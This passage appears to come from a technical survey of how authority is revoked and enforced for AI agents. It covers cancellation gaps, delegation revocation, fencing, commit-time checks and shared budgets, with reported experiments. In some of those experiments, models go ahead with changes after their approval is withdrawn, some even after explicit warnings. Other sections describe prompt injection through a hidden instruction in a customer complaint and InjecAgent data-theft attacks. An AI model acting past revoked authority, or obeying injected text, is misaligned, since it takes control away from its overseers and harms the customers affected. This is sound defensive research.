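An operator who wants to stop an agent may press cancel before thinking about its token. In Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a set of small test programs shows that this often leaves an action running. Khan tested six agent frameworks without using a language model, so that any failure came from the framework. Each program started a tool, stopped the run and recorded whether the tool's effect happened afterwards:

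| Framework | After a cancellation | After a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect happened | Effect happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect happened | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect happened | Effect happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect happened | No late effect, or the framework refused to set the deadline |
| CrewAI | Effect happened | The framework reported the timeout only after the effect |
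| LangGraph.js | Effect happened | Effect happened |

In the five Python frameworks, the cancellation failures involved tools running on a worker thread, a separate line of work inside the program. Cancelling made the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. Three of these frameworks stopped the same tool correctly when Khan wrote it as a coroutine, a kind of function that Python can interrupt whenever it pauses. The JavaScript framework LangGraph.js had no equivalent protection. An operator who presses cancel usually doesn't know which kind of tool is running.

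The deadline results vary more, partly because LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

Pauses for a person's approval had a different gap. Five of the frameworks can pause before an action, but the pause held only that action. If the model had requested another action in the same step, the framework carried it out while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly arranged workflows on LangGraph to find which effects a pause holds back. All 577 effects in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step did.

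Live models sometimes trigger this failure. In Khan's tests on purpose-written tasks, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, every run in which the model requested the two kinds of action together. In more natural customer service conversations, the models requested changes one at a time, so the failure did not occur unless an attacker's instructions provoked it.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each step of a long job so that the job can resume after a crash. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running tool only when the tool sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. A tool that sent heartbeats stopped in time, but one that sent none finished its action after the cancellation.

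Khan's remedy, SoundGate, sends every effect through a separate program outside the framework, and that program refuses anything from a cancelled run. It blocked all the failures in Khan's tests and added about 1 ms to each write. Like other checks of this kind, it cannot stop an action that reaches the outside service by another route.

### Withdrawing one link in a delegation chain

It is harder to define what stopping an agent means when agents share helpers. Suppose the refund agent and a delivery agent both use an address-checking agent, which uses a courier company's tracking agent. The manager withdraws the refund agent's right to use the address checker. The delivery agent still uses the address checker, so shutting it down would interrupt legitimate deliveries.

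Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for this case. They treat the agents as points in a graph G, with an arrow for each delegation. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the shop. When somebody withdraws a delegation e, the agents that lose authority are:

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some path leads to. A program can find the answer by following the arrows twice, once with e and once without it. In the example, no agent loses authority. If the delivery agent had not used the address checker, both the address checker and the courier's tracking agent would have lost authority.

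Simpler rules withdraw either too much access or too little. A full cascade cuts off everything below the withdrawn link, so the delivery agent would also lose the address checker. A cascade that stops at the edge of one organisation would leave the courier's agent with access it should lose. Liu and colleagues compared both with their own rule on delegations recorded from LangGraph workflows. In all 320 test cases where a shared agent still had another valid path, their rule kept the agent and the full cascade removed it. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation, the one-organisation cascade missed at least one agent. Each workflow ran twenty times, so these cases represent far fewer distinct designs.

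When several links are withdrawn together, a program must calculate their combined effect. Suppose the manager ends both the refund agent's and the delivery agent's use of the address checker. A program that considers each link separately finds a path through the other one each time, so it removes no agents. In about 40,000 tests on random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

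VERA assumes that one valid path is enough, so a shop that required two managers to approve an agent would need a different rule. VERA also relies on other software to deliver the revocation, so the failure with the disconnected gateways could still occur. Finally, the rule determines which agents keep their authority but doesn't account for the jobs they have already accepted. For example, the address checker might still be working on a request from the refund agent when its only remaining authority comes from the delivery agent.

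### Queued messages, callbacks and reservations

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which work has already left the agent when its permission is withdrawn. A remote worker serves two sources of authority. Under one of them, an agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program exit. Each of these confirmations is accurate, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker later reads it and turns the reservation into a real effect.

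The shop could have the same problem if its agent put refunds into a queue for an overnight payment run. Scheduled jobs and callbacks, which trigger another program when something happens, can also outlast the agent. Shutting down the shared worker would stop the message, but also the legitimate work under B.

Zhu and Wang call their goal root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as the manager's grant to the refund agent. The system reaches quiescence for that root when the old grant can no longer cause any new protected effect, even though other work may continue. Their protocol works as follows:

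1. A central record retires the grant and gives the root a new version number. From then on, nobody can use the old version to create or extend permissions. The record also fixes the list of services to check and the messages still in transit.
2. The system finds every task, credential, message and reservation that relies on the old grant.
3. Each service that can cause an effect installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything relying on the old version.
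4. The system accounts for every item. An item may have ended, expired, met a fence or taken effect before the fence went up, in which case the service writes a receipt. Legitimate work can also move to another current grant, but only after a new authorization decision for the same operation.
5. The system matches every message that one service sent with a record of what happened to it at the other end. Otherwise both services could report that they had nothing left while a message was travelling between them.
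6. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports. It declares quiescence only if they are complete and consistent. If it finds live work, the answer is "not quiescent", and if evidence is missing, the answer is "indeterminate". Waiting longer never turns a missing answer into success.

The fourth step depends on why the work was allowed. If A and B had separately authorized the worker's job, it could continue under B. If the job needed both, retiring A ends the worker's authority to do it. Without a new decision, the worker could claim B's permission for something that only A had allowed.

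Zhu and Wang tested a local version with 17 cases, using a separate worker program and harmless records in place of real payments. Seven of the cases sent in an effect that the worker had scheduled before the operator tried to stop it:

| What the operator had done | Cases | The late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Received confirmation of the cancellation | 2 | Accepted |
| Also retired the grant, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
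| Also installed a fence | 2 | Refused |
| Installed a fence, then restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| Installed a fence while another process held outdated data | 1 | Refused |

The other ten cases covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit and work that could continue under another grant. All 17 gave the expected result. A separate checking program produced the same result in every case and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

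The comparison shows that, in this software, the fence stopped the late effect but the cancellation did not. It does not test whether real services can meet the protocol's requirements. The operator must know every service involved, and each service must install a fence and account for its work. If even one provider offers no way to query or block pending work, the verifier can never declare quiescence.

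The shop could still use the fence without the rest of the protocol. Its payment service could store the number of the current grant and compare it with the number on each refund just before paying. The overnight run would then reject the old refunds, even though nobody had deleted them from the queue.

### A queued read and a later write

Nexilume Research (2026), in *Nexus*, tested revocation in a working platform that runs agents across cloud servers and users' devices. In each of six pairs of trials, an agent had to read one file and then write another. After the platform authorized and queued the read, the testers either withdrew or confirmed the agent's permissions. They restarted the software on the user's computer in both cases, so an ordinary interruption could not explain any difference in the results.

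All six agents that kept their permissions finished the task. The six that lost them still completed the queued read, but the platform refused to create the write command, and no output file appeared. The agent's program still had a copy of its original, full permissions, so the refusal came from a new check of the current ones.

Nexus rechecks authority before sending out more work but lets work it has already authorized finish. This avoids leaving commands half done and is reasonable for a harmless read, but it would be a poor rule for the shop if the queued command were a refund, or a read of customer records that an attacker had requested. A fence on the user's computer could have refused the queued read too. Six pairs on one developer's own platform are enough to demonstrate the behaviour but not to estimate how reliable it is.

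In *Nexus*, the platform may wait for a tool call to return before it records a cancellation as complete, because the action may still be running after the request to cancel.

### What revocation cannot undo

The agent had paid twenty refunds before 10:30, and withdrawing its permission does not bring the money back. Zhu and Wang's protocol records effects that came before the fence but does not reverse them. Reversing one is a new action that needs its own authority. To recover a refund, the shop might charge the customer's card again, but the charge could fail or be unlawful without the customer's consent.

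An agent also keeps what it has learned after its permission is revoked. In Parakhin's example, an agent reads 50 records and then loses access to the database, but the records remain in its context, the text the model works from. Zhou and Zhang point out that cached results can also outlast access to their source. To contain the information, the shop would have to delete these copies and stop the agent from sending their contents elsewhere.

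Copied information can include new means of access. The Drift attacker, for example, searched the stolen data for passwords. Revoking Drift's tokens stopped further exports through those tokens, but the passwords kept working until each owner changed them. An agent that can create credentials raises the same problem, because a key it makes at 10:20 may keep working after the manager revokes the agent's token at 10:30.

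An agent's long-term memory can also preserve a rule that no longer applies. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems by storing a revoked policy together with its replacement and then asking an ordinary question. Two of the five returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher. Agents using these two systems chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The paper proposes a guard that checks whether a fact is still valid each time the agent reads it. This guard works when the memory system shows the revocation label or the two policies plainly conflict.

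These were outdated facts, not credentials, so they gave the agents no power to act. If the memory of the shop's agent still lists refunds as allowed, the agent may keep requesting them and promising them to customers, but the payment service can refuse every request.

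## Can authority change between the check and the effect?

Even a check made just before a refund can be out of date by the time the payment service records the transfer.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of this problem in agents built on language models. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo and removed those about prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call. In 56 of the remaining 66, they found an early call that read something, such as a calendar, and a later call that depended on it staying the same. Nobody attacked the agents, so the count of 56 shows how many tasks a badly timed change could disrupt, not how often this happens.

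They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o. The first, rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans, reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. For the second, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked risky pairs of tools, and a monitor watched for those pairs. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model answers and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

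The third remedy fuses two tools into one, so the model doesn't have to read the first result before it requests the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning indivisible, but another program can still change the data during those 0.07 seconds. Fusing also adds no check of authority, so a fused tool that looked up an order and refunded it would keep issuing refunds after the manager had withdrawn permission.

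With all three remedies together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. These shares seem too low, because the researchers had found 55 vulnerable plans by hand in the same 66 tasks. The paper does not explain the difference, but the researchers may have used the monitor to count vulnerable runs. Its 14% detection rate would then explain the first figure, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

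In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted to the gap between check and effect. Rashidi attributes both this gap and permissions that outlast their task to authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever".

### What must hold at the commit point

A shorter gap makes a badly timed change less likely, but Santos-Grueiro wants to rule it out. Commit-time authorization, in that paper's definition, requires up to five things to be true at the moment of the effect. For the $80 refund they might be:

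| Requirement | Question at the commit point |
|---|---|
| A live grant | Does somebody's approval of this refund still stand? |
| Current facts | Is the order still as it was when that person approved the refund? |
| Completed dependencies | Has the warehouse confirmed the return, if the refund had to wait for that? |
| Exact-effect binding | Is the request for $80 on order 5512, exactly as approved? |
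| A permitted path | May this run of the agent still act, or has someone cancelled it? |

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. The other three apply only if the policy for that kind of action includes them.

An approval can fail to cover an action even if nothing changes between the check and the effect. In 12 of the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro reviewed, the approval never covered the action.

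Different services often know the answers. An approval service knows whether the grant stands, the order database knows the facts, and the program that coordinates the agents knows whether a run is still active. Each service signs a claim about its own part. A set of claims that together authorize one action is called a justification, and an action needs one justification that is complete by itself:

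```
Required:  there is one justification J such that,
           for every requirement, J's own claim is valid now

Too weak:  for every requirement, there is some justification
           whose claim is valid now
```

The required rule still allows alternatives. If two managers separately approve the same refund and one changes her mind, the refund can go ahead on the other's approval. The single-lease rule in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* has the same structure, and Santos-Grueiro extends it to claims from several services.

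### Two approvals that do not add up to one

An agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42. Its manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 but soon revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approval still stand? | Yes | No |
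| Which version did the manager approve changing? | 7 | 8 |
| Is that the ticket's current version? | No | Yes |

A careless check tests separately whether the change has a live approval and whether a claim matches the ticket's current version. Approval 3 passes the first test, and the claim that came with approval 4 passes the second. Both claims are genuine and current, so the check allows the change, even though the only approval anyone gave for version 8 has been revoked.

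Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every signed claim to identify the justification it belongs to. The check then rejects the mixture because its claims identify different justifications. When Santos-Grueiro removed this comparison from the software, the mixture got through. Restoring the comparison blocked the change again. If the manager reinstated approval 4, that approval's own claims would form a complete justification and the change could go ahead.

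The comparison relies on services to sign correct claims. If the approval service used one identifier for both approvals, or paired approval 3 with version 8, the check would accept a change that nobody had approved. A simpler design avoids part of the problem by writing the version number into the approval.

Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in test cases built to produce it, and none of the 17 advisories describes an example of it. The failure gives designers a reason to keep related evidence together, but nobody has shown that it has caused harm in practice.

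### Checking and writing in one step

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, checks twice. The agent proposes an action and names justifications for it, but cannot create or alter the claims in them. Each service has an adapter, a small program that collects the signed claims from their owners. CommitGate verifies the signatures, looks up the current facts and selects the first complete justification. This result is provisional because the facts can still change before the action happens.

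The service that makes the change therefore checks again, in the same step as the write. For ticket 42 at version 7, the step could look like this:

```
lock the approval and the ticket
if approval 3 still stands and the ticket is at version 7:
    change the status
    move the ticket to version 8
otherwise:
    change nothing
release the lock
```

If the manager tries to revoke approval 3 while the service holds the lock, the revocation has to wait. It therefore takes effect either before the check, which then blocks the change, or after a change that the approval still covered. Santos-Grueiro tested a similar write with and without such a lock. The revocation waited when the lock was in place, but otherwise it took effect between the check and the write, and the write still went ahead.

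The guarantee comes from this last step, so a service that performs all the checks at that point is just as safe without CommitGate. CommitGate mainly reduces the amount of code developers have to write. The same 227 lines of evaluation code worked unchanged with ticket, browser, Git and database services, and CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer than another authorizer. It can also report which piece of evidence is missing.

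Designers have to lock the data that a permission decision depends on, which may not be the data the action changes. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit, from different accounts. Both checks run while the total is still 9, so both transfers are allowed and the team ends up at 11. Locking the accounts would not have prevented this, because each agent changed a different account, while both decisions depended on the team's running total.

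Peng proposes a rule called policy-state serializability. The result must be one the system could have reached by handling the actions one at a time and checking each against the current facts just before it took effect. In the example, the second transfer would fail because 10 credits had already been spent. One lock on the whole system would satisfy the rule, but actions would have to run one at a time. Peng's prototype instead has each service declare which facts its policies read and its actions change, so that unrelated actions can run at the same time.

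The same problem arises when an approval takes hours. Suppose the shop's manager is considering a $100 refund while the agent uses up the day's budget on other refunds. The system must either reserve $100 while she decides or check the budget again when she answers.

### When another service holds the approval

A service can lock only the data it controls. If the shop keeps approvals in one service and payments in another, the payment service can check whether an approval still stands, but the answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

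For this case, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation that names the approval, the exact refund, the version of the order, an expiry time and a unique number. The payment service validates the reservation and marks it as used in the same transaction that records the payment. If the agent presents the reservation again, the payment service finds the number in its records and rejects the request.

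The drawback is that revoking the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued. If a reservation lasts for a time τ, and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the payment service can accept it until at most

```
τ + 2ε
```

after its issue. The clock error counts twice because the approval service's clock may run fast, which sets the expiry time too late, while the payment service's clock runs slow, which makes it reach that time later still. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 10.002 seconds. A reservation can outlive the approval by almost that long if the manager revokes it just after the approval service issues the reservation.

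Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with a reservation on a simulated clock. The approval service issued the reservation at tick 10 and set it to expire at tick 12. The manager's side revoked the approval at tick 11. The reservation still worked at tick 12, but the service refused it at tick 13 and refused a second use.

For the shop, this is far better than a one-hour token. The agent handles one complaint at a time, so at 10:30 it would hold at most one unused reservation, and the manager's decision would stop at least nineteen of the remaining twenty refunds. An agent that had collected many reservations in advance could still use all of them until they expired. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk, but the contention tests showed that it also causes more of the legitimate actions to arrive too late.

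The approval service also checks the dependencies and the permitted path only when it issues the reservation. If someone cancels the agent's run a second later, the reservation still works.

To make revocation immediate, the shop would need reservations that the approval service can recall, or a way for both services to commit the change together. CONTINUITY, another authorization design, rechecks at the moment of the action whether someone has revoked the original approval. When Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's published code, it refused a permit after the approval was revoked, whereas CommitGate would have accepted an unexpired reservation. But CONTINUITY allowed a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket to be used on version 8, which CommitGate refuses.

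### What an ordinary recheck misses

Santos-Grueiro compared an indivisible check with an ordinary recheck just before the write. The test used three small services, which controlled a web page, a ticket system and the work of several agents. Each service received four authorized requests and four unauthorized ones. All the defences let the 12 authorized requests through. The table shows how many of the 12 unauthorized requests succeeded:

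| Why the request was unauthorized | No check | Ordinary recheck | Indivisible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something changed before the check | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Something changed after the check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The evidence was forged | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Required evidence was missing | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The nine failures make rechecking look worse than it is. This recheck covered only the state of the resource, such as the ticket's version. Six of the nine requests got through because the recheck did not cover the relevant evidence, and a more thorough one could have caught them. Only the other three, in which the change came after the check, show the effect of timing.

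A second test isolates timing better. Here the approvals and the tickets belonged to separate services, and the ticket itself never changed. Santos-Grueiro had the approval withdrawn either before or after the first check:

| Defence | Withdrawn before the check | Withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change made | Change made |
| Check of the ticket's version during the write | Change made | Change made |
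| Recheck of both services just before the write | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs. The version check failed despite being indivisible, because it tested a fact that had not changed. The recheck tested the right fact but ran too early.

In the runs that produced the last result, however, the withdrawal always came before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the service refused to issue one. If the withdrawal had come just after the reservation was issued, the change would have gone through, as it did in the test with the simulated clock.

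A system that controls when an agent's pending effects may go ahead still needs this check. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, one such system, Atomix, released ten publications that all met its release conditions, but six had no current approval. With an authority check inside the final database transaction, the same setup published the four that had current approval and refused the other six.

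### What models do when nobody stops them

A protected service refuses an unauthorized action whichever model requests it. Santos-Grueiro also tested how models behave without that protection. Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, under instructions to make the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool it could use to ask about the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorized:

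| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests, which makes its results harder to compare with the others.

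Without a signal, each model completed the task with an unauthorized change in most runs. This was often unavoidable, because the agents' ordinary reading tools could reveal the change in authority in only 14 of the 36 runs. In the other 22, any completed task automatically counted as unauthorized. But the models also missed most of the changes in authority they could have found. Even GPT and Sonnet went ahead in 8 and 9 of the 14 runs, respectively.

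A notice almost solved the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. It helped Qwen less, mainly because in 12 of its 15 remaining failures Qwen sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only if the model used it. After the change, GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

Some models act even after an explicit warning. In a simpler experiment, the environment marked the evidence as invalid just before the model decided whether to act. Qwen acted in 207 of 215 such cases, GPT in 4, and Gemma and Sonnet in none.

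When Santos-Grueiro repeated the 18 tasks with protected services, no unauthorized change occurred. The design guaranteed this result, because the services and the program that labelled the results applied the same rule, but it did not determine what the models would do after a refusal. In 42 of each model's protected runs, the agent could still finish legitimately, for instance by getting its evidence renewed. GPT did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

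#### Full marks for an unauthorized change

Benchmarks can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from τ-bench (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account holder could revoke. In 15 runs, three for each of five models, the permission ended just before the agent's first change. The agent made the change anyway in 13 of them, and the official scorer gave all 13 full credit.

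The scorer only compares the final contents of the shop's database with what was expected. Santos-Grueiro added the revocable permission, which was not part of the benchmark's own rules. But a company that chose an agent by its score would not learn whether the agent respects a revocation. Every model whose status query showed the revocation withheld the change. When the service was protected, no revoked changes went through, which the design again guaranteed.

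#### Code that passed its tests

The longest tasks used OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. Agents had to fix two real bugs from the history of Requests, a Python library, then test the fix and publish it to a production branch. In some runs, the release service withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. The instructions included a command for checking the status and required the agent to publish to a separately approved staging branch if it lost the production approval.

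When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, all 12 GPT, Fable and Sonnet runs with a withdrawn approval published to production. This was expected, because the service did not check approvals. The code passed its tests each time, so a team that looked only at the tests would have missed the problem.

With the full check, none of the withdrawn approvals led to a production release, and all 12 runs with a valid approval published normally. After a silent withdrawal, the agents tried production first without asking for the status, were refused, and then published to staging in 11 of 12 runs. In the remaining run, the agent stopped. The refusal therefore didn't waste the work, although the instructions had told the agents exactly where to go next. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval, so their results provide little evidence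 about authority.

### Version numbers for authority

If an action waits in a queue, the system needs a quick way to tell whether the decision behind it is still current. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a version number called the authority epoch. The system works out how much authority the current evidence justifies, within a ceiling the principal has set. Whenever that amount changes, the epoch goes up by one, even if the agent has gained authority.

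In the paper's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When a worker program takes the order from the queue, it rejects the order because epoch 41 is no longer current. The agent can ask again, but it needs a new decision under epoch 42.

The market in this example might have become more volatile since the agent was tested, so the test results no longer justify the old limit. Nobody edited a policy or revoked a credential, so a system that checked only for policy edits would have sent the order.

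The epoch covers the agent's general authority, but an approval for a single action can also lapse. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has passed its required compliance review. If the reviewer withdraws the clearance, the agent's general limit and the epoch stay the same. The paper therefore proposes a second number, the authorization-basis version, which increases when a change like this should trigger a new review of earlier decisions. The system rejects an action if any number it must check is out of date.

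Because the agent has one epoch for all its authority, lowering the trading limit also invalidates waiting actions unrelated to the limit. The service-wide counters that blocked harmless ticket updates had the same weakness.

In a small test of the epoch, an action approved under epoch 1 reached a local gateway after the system had moved to epoch 2, and the gateway rejected it before contacting a simulated broker. The test did not include a queue, and the prototype does not have the second version number. The epoch also goes up only after the system detects a change. If nobody reports the volatile market, the epoch stays at 41 and the old order goes through.

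### What the guarantees need

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of commit-time authorization in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The central theorem is that every recorded change had a complete, valid justification at the moment it happened, provided that every change goes through the protected service and that the check and the write are one step. Other proofs show that the guarantee fails without these conditions. For example, if the service applies an earlier decision after a revocation, an unauthorized change can succeed.

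The policy must also name every fact that matters, such as the order's refund history, and the information about those facts must be accurate. When Santos-Grueiro gave CommitGate false reports that the evidence was current, its first check passed on all three services.

The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python programs that implement it. The two prototypes with separate approval and resource services also lack a reliable record of which version each approval was for, which the strongest theorem requires.

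The hardest condition to meet is often the indivisible step, because it needs help from whoever controls the effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* compares five arrangements, here with a payment through an outside bank:

| Where the system compares version numbers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When it accepts the request | Authority can change while the payment waits |
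| Just before it calls the bank | Authority can change before the bank accepts the payment |
| When it creates its own protected payment instruction | Authority can change between the instruction and the bank's acceptance |
| At the bank, which rejects old version numbers | The result depends on how the bank orders updates and payments |
| In the same transaction as the change | A change that nobody has recorded yet goes unnoticed |

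The shop can use the last arrangement for records in its own database, but probably not for money that leaves through a card company, which has no access to the manager's decisions. The shop can make sure that it creates a payment instruction only with current approval, and it can check again before sending the instruction. If the manager withdraws approval after that, it may be too late to stop the payment.

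A web page can change between an agent's decision and its click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages and found this time-of-check to time-of-use problem in all of them. In their real-world example, an advertisement on the Forbes homepage can appear over the place an agent has decided to click, so the agent opens the advertisement. A price can also change while the agent is deciding to buy, even though the button stays where it was. An attacker who controls the page can time such changes to fall between the agent's look and its click.

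Browsers have no standard way for an agent to freeze a page while it decides what to do. Jiang and colleagues therefore record changes to the page while the model is choosing an action, and cancel the action if a change could affect it. This cuts the gap between check and action from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. A change in that time can still redirect the click, so an agent that buys things or moves money is safer using a service that accepts conditions with the request, such as a maximum price, and enforces them when it completes the transaction.

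## What can a check on single actions not see?

A check made in the same step as a refund can guarantee that the manager still permits the refund. The decision can still be wrong, because it depends only on the information the check receives. Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund on order 5512, either on a day when it has refunded nothing or on a day when it has used up its budget. If the check receives only the request, it can't distinguish the two cases and must give the same answer in both.

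*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general form of this limit. A decision-maker can always act correctly if and only if, for every set of situations it cannot tell apart, at least one action is right in all of them. When no such action exists, better reasoning doesn't help, because the decision-maker lacks the fact that distinguishes the situations. Refusing both refunds would protect the budget but turn away a customer the shop wanted to repay.

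### Small refunds and a shared total

The shop allows $100 per refund and $2,000 a day. Forty refunds of $80 are each under the $100 limit but total $3,200, so the check has to add up the day's refunds and block any after the twenty-fifth. The Open Agent Passport does not keep such a total, but Uchibeke reports that a draft of its next version adds one for each agent.

A total for each agent is still not enough when agents share a limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent has permission to buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each one purchase. Both obey their limits, and the user gets two items. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agents' identities and delegated permissions, has the same gap. Each token carries a spending ceiling, so two 50-cent tokens permit a dollar in total. AIP leaves tracking the sum to the software that runs the agents.

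Telling agents how much of a shared limit they have used does not reliably keep them within it. Heng gave a team of three agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five ordinary runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the twenty-first command, no run exceeded the limit, and the agents completed at least as much of the task on average. Five runs of one task are weak evidence of how often teams exceed their limits, but the refusal works whatever the agents decide.

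The software has to check the budget and set the money aside together:

```
in one indivisible step:
    if spent + reserved + 80 is at most 2,000:
        add 80 to reserved and allow the refund
    otherwise:
        refuse it
```

If checking the balance and reserving the money were separate steps, two agents could both take the last $80, just as the two transfers in Peng's example both used the team's last credit. Once the payment service confirms a refund, its $80 moves from reserved to spent. If the payment definitely failed, the $80 becomes available again.

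A payment is harder to account for when no reply arrives. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a budget of two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the system assumes the payment failed and returns A's share to the budget. Worker B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments from a budget of two. Zhu and Wang's rule keeps the money reserved until the payment service provides proof of what happened, or permanently if it never can. The rule kept the budget intact in their simulations of crashes and lost messages, but they have not tried it in a live system.

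Retries can also spend a budget twice. A service can recognise a repeated request if both attempts carry the same identifier. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may split the request or switch to another tool, so the new attempt no longer matches the old one.

If agents must keep working while they cannot reach the shared record, the system has to divide the budget among them beforehand. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, does this when one agent hands work to another, taking the second agent's allowance out of the first's. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance. Even without such errors, an agent that runs out cannot use what another has left over.

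Someone can also get around a task's budget by dividing the job into several tasks. Ten tasks with $2,000 each allow $20,000, so Wei and Xiong add a limit on each principal's total across all its tasks.

### Permitted actions that should not be combined

Some harmful sequences can't be caught by keeping a running total. An agent's job may require it to read customer records and to email outsiders, but it should not email the records to outsiders. PCAS, described earlier, looks for such cases by tracing which events each action depended on. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a simpler method, which records the types of action an agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading private data and sending something outside. Forbidding longer sequences also catches an agent that copies the data into a new file before sending it.

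Muruaga applied these rules to InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 scripted attacks. The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, as expected, because each attempt contained a pair on the list. Of the 510 attacks that caused harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough to cause the harm.

The method does not determine whether an email contains the private data, so it can block harmless work. In tests on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the whole system reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The history also restarts with each session, so an agent can get past the rule by reading the records in one session and sending them in the next.

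### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

An action can satisfy every rule and still defeat the principal's purpose. For example, an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint can make the agent a confused deputy that also refunds another customer's order without exceeding any limit.

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, prevents such text from adding steps to the agent's plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain its design in *CaMeLoT*, their extension of it. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts particular values from it. For one complaint, the program might be:

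```
text    = read_complaint(5512)
damaged = extract(text, "did the goods arrive damaged?")
address = extract(text, "the customer's email address")
if damaged:
    refund(5512, 80)
    send_email(address, "Your refund is on its way")
```

Here `extract` calls the second model. The planning model never reads the complaint, so an instruction hidden in it cannot add a refund for order 5513, but it can still change the address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and applies a policy to those labels at every tool call. If the shop required the address to come from its own order records, CaMeL would refuse this email.

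A customer can also lie about the damage, which leads the program to take the refund branch. CaMeL protects against added steps, but it permits this refund because the branch was in the plan from the start. To detect the lie, the shop would need evidence from outside the complaint, such as a photograph or the returned goods.

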